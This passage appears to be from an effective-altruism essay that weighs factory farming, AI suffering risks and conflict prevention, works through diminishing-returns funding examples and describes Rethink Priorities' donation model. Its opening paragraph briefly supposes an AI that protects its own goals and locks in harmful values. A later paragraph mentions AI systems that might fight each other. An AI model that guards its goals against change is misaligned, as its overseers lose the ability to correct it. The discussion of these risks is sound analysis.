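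Short AI timelines could also make attitudes to animals more important, if advanced AI makes the values of whoever controls it permanent. 80,000 Hours thinks this is very unlikely to happen to values that permit factory farming, partly because it puts the chance of a stable totalitarian regime arising in the next hundred years at about 1 in 330. This view may be too optimistic, since an AI that protected its own goals could preserve such values without a human dictator.

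In May, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a model that directs donations. At launch, under a worldview with a 10% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model cut the score of every fund not working on AI risk by 10%, so ten hens helped per dollar would count as nine. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now also describes a separate multiplier for other ways AI could change a fund's results. A multiplier of 0.3 would reduce the nine hens to 2.7. The choice of multiplier is a guess, and it could affect the score much more than the chance of catastrophe does.

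AI timelines also affect when to give. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* points out that someone who expects very high investment returns from AI might save much of their money for later. It adds that markets can crash, governments may seize the gains, and donors can lose interest. People who worry about AI safety, or who don't expect transformative AI within a decade, have reason to give more now.

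### Measures that could help with several sources

Some projects might reduce suffering from farming, war and AI at once. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, borrows from disaster planning the idea of a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe without being a catastrophe itself. Bad government, for example, can delay the rescue after an earthquake. His factors include advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, weak security and law enforcement, and polarisation between groups with diverging values. One reader proposed adding anything that lets organisms survive and reproduce regardless of how they feel, such as genetic engineering. Fast-growing broilers are already close to this.

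Suppose ten separate scenarios each have a 0.1% chance of happening, and less polarisation would make every one of them 10% less likely. That would lower the total risk as much as eliminating one scenario completely, and nobody would have to know in advance which scenario was coming. DiGiovanni notes that a broad measure has more ways to go wrong than a targeted one because it changes many things at once, while a targeted measure fails if it is based on a mistaken model of the danger.

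Encouraging people to care about more kinds of sentient beings could help farmed animals now and protect digital minds later. But people who value digital minds may create so many more of them that more have miserable lives. Campaigning for one set of values can also provoke others to campaign against it. DiGiovanni therefore favours arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they disagreed about suffering. He also suggests challenging the belief that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, which could matter for war, cruel rulers and what AI learns from people.

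Preventing conflict helps people immediately and could slow the race to build powerful AI. But a peace deal may keep a brutal government in power. It may also increase animal farming by making people richer, because people eat more meat as their incomes rise, at least up to a point.

Organisations can guard against malevolent leaders more easily with internal controls than with personality tests that nobody has yet developed. AI companies could strengthen their defences against hackers and make sure no single executive controls their most capable systems. These measures seem useful whatever one thinks about s-risks. Screening for dangerous traits is riskier because an ambitious official could use the test to disqualify rivals.

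International cooperation could let AI developers spend more time on safety. Companies that coordinate could also avoid training AI systems with incompatible ideas of a fair deal, which might later lead the systems to fight each other. Within a country, a political system that rewards compromise helps minorities with strong concerns. If 10% of voters care deeply about animals and can trade support with other groups, they may win protections that they would never get under simple majority rule. The same institutions could do harm if the parties agreed on something cruel. A world government with enough power to stop an AI race might also be able to make its own mistakes permanent.

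### One cause or several?

Rethink Priorities is "highly skeptical" of putting all resources into one cause, because doing so requires great confidence about moral weights, risk and the effects of our actions. It also points to diminishing returns, since a field's best projects tend to get money first. How much diminishing returns matter depends on the size of the gift.

Take a funder with $200 million, the budget that Rethink Priorities assumes in its model. Let v be the suffering that the next dollar prevents now, F what the field already spends, and x the new money in the same units. A simple rule for diminishing returns is

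value of the next dollar = v × F / (F + x)

Suppose farmed animals and conflict prevention each receive $290 million and AI s-risk research receives $10 million. The funder considers two sets of assumptions, with invented scores:

| Assumptions | Hen campaigns | AI s-risk research | Conflict prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects in the next 20 years count | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| All effects count | 10 | 100 | 20 |

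Under the near-term assumptions, all $200 million should go to helping hens, because even the last dollar scores 5.9, well above any other option. Under the long-term assumptions, AI research should get about $64 million and conflict prevention about $136 million. AI research starts with a score five times that of conflict prevention, but it gets less than half as much money because the field is so small that its score falls quickly, from 100 to 13.6, as funding grows.

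Suppose the funder can't decide between the two sets of assumptions, so it gives half the money to hens and divides the rest as the long-term assumptions recommend. Hens get $100 million, AI research gets $49 million and conflict prevention gets $51 million. The next table shows how much suffering this split prevents, as a share of the most that $200 million could prevent under each set of assumptions.

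| Allocation | If only the next 20 years count | If all effects count |
|---|---|---|
| All to hens | 100% | 36% |
| AI research and conflict prevention | 7% | 100% |
| Half to hens, half to the others | 60% | 84% |

The mixed allocation is not the best of these three options under either set of assumptions, but it avoids the worst mistakes. If both sets are equally likely, it also prevents the most suffering on average.

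This reasoning doesn't apply to the donor with $10,000, because her whole gift would lower the score of AI research only from 100 to about 99.9. If she gives each set of assumptions a 50% chance, AI research averages about 50 and hens 10, so splitting her money would prevent less suffering in expectation than giving it all to AI research. If one cause is a hundred times better than the other, giving half to the worse one wastes almost half the gift.

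Her choice depends on what other donors do. If 20,000 people with $10,000 each followed the same advice, they would together have as much money as the $200 million funder, and it would be a mistake for all of them to give to AI research. Before choosing, she should find out which fields have less money than a sensible overall portfolio would give them. She could also give to a pooled fund and let its managers keep track of this.

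Rethink Priorities' fund does this with eight other funds, covering global health, animals, AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Its model allocates money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score after each step, much as in the example. The fund had allocated more than $700,000 by the time of its first distribution. The recommendation combines 14 worldviews that differ on animals, risk and the future, using several of the methods for handling moral uncertainty.

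The far future can easily dominate such a model. Suppose each dollar spent preventing a catastrophe saves one year of life in the near term and a million years of life in the period beyond 500 years from now. A weight of only 0.1% on the later period makes it count a thousand times as much as the near term, while a weight of zero removes it. When a reader asked, Rethink Priorities confirmed that the result can be very sensitive to this weight. Some of its worldviews give the distant future no weight.

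A donor who cares mainly about suffering should be careful with the results. The model measures work on catastrophic risks by the years of life it saves, so a future full of miserable minds scores no worse than an empty one. The model has no fund for s-risks, and digital minds are only on a list of possible additions. Its measure for animal work, years of suffering avoided, fits her concern much better.

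Nick Laing, a reader interested in global health, worried that too many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the list of names was wrong and that critics could examine the published assumptions. Publishing them is a good safeguard, but a model with hundreds of judgement calls can still be biased even if none of them is clearly wrong. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from organisations behind some of the funds it recommends.

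### What organisations prioritise now

80,000 Hours puts AI first, mainly because it thinks AI poses a much larger existential risk than other sources do. It ranks nuclear war above factory farming, but the person who wrote its factory farming article disagrees. He guesses that a few decades of factory farming are about 100 times as large a problem as the immediate effects of a major nuclear war. He thinks the risk of extinction or permanent collapse makes up between 10% and 90% of nuclear war's total importance, so the total is between 1.1 and 10 times the immediate effects. On these estimates, factory farming is still at least ten times as large a problem as nuclear war. He still ranks it below AI.

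The same organisation lists s-risks as "sometimes recommended", partly because it thinks they are unlikely, though it admits that this is hard to know with so little research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on s-risks from AI and makes grants for related research. The Center for Reducing Suffering works more on ethics and on broad measures such as political reform, which would still be useful if the worst dangers are ones nobody has described yet. The Humane League continues to fund cage-free campaigns, and a growing share of the difficulty is getting reluctant companies to honor their pledges.

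Rethink Priorities gives animal welfare a relatively large share of its fund. It argues that farmed animals are numerous, that some projects help many of them cheaply, and that the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. It doesn't give animal welfare all the money, partly because it is also concerned about future people. It is less confident about how it divides the rest among AI, biological and nuclear risks, because that depends on guesses about how much each contributes to the chance of extinction.
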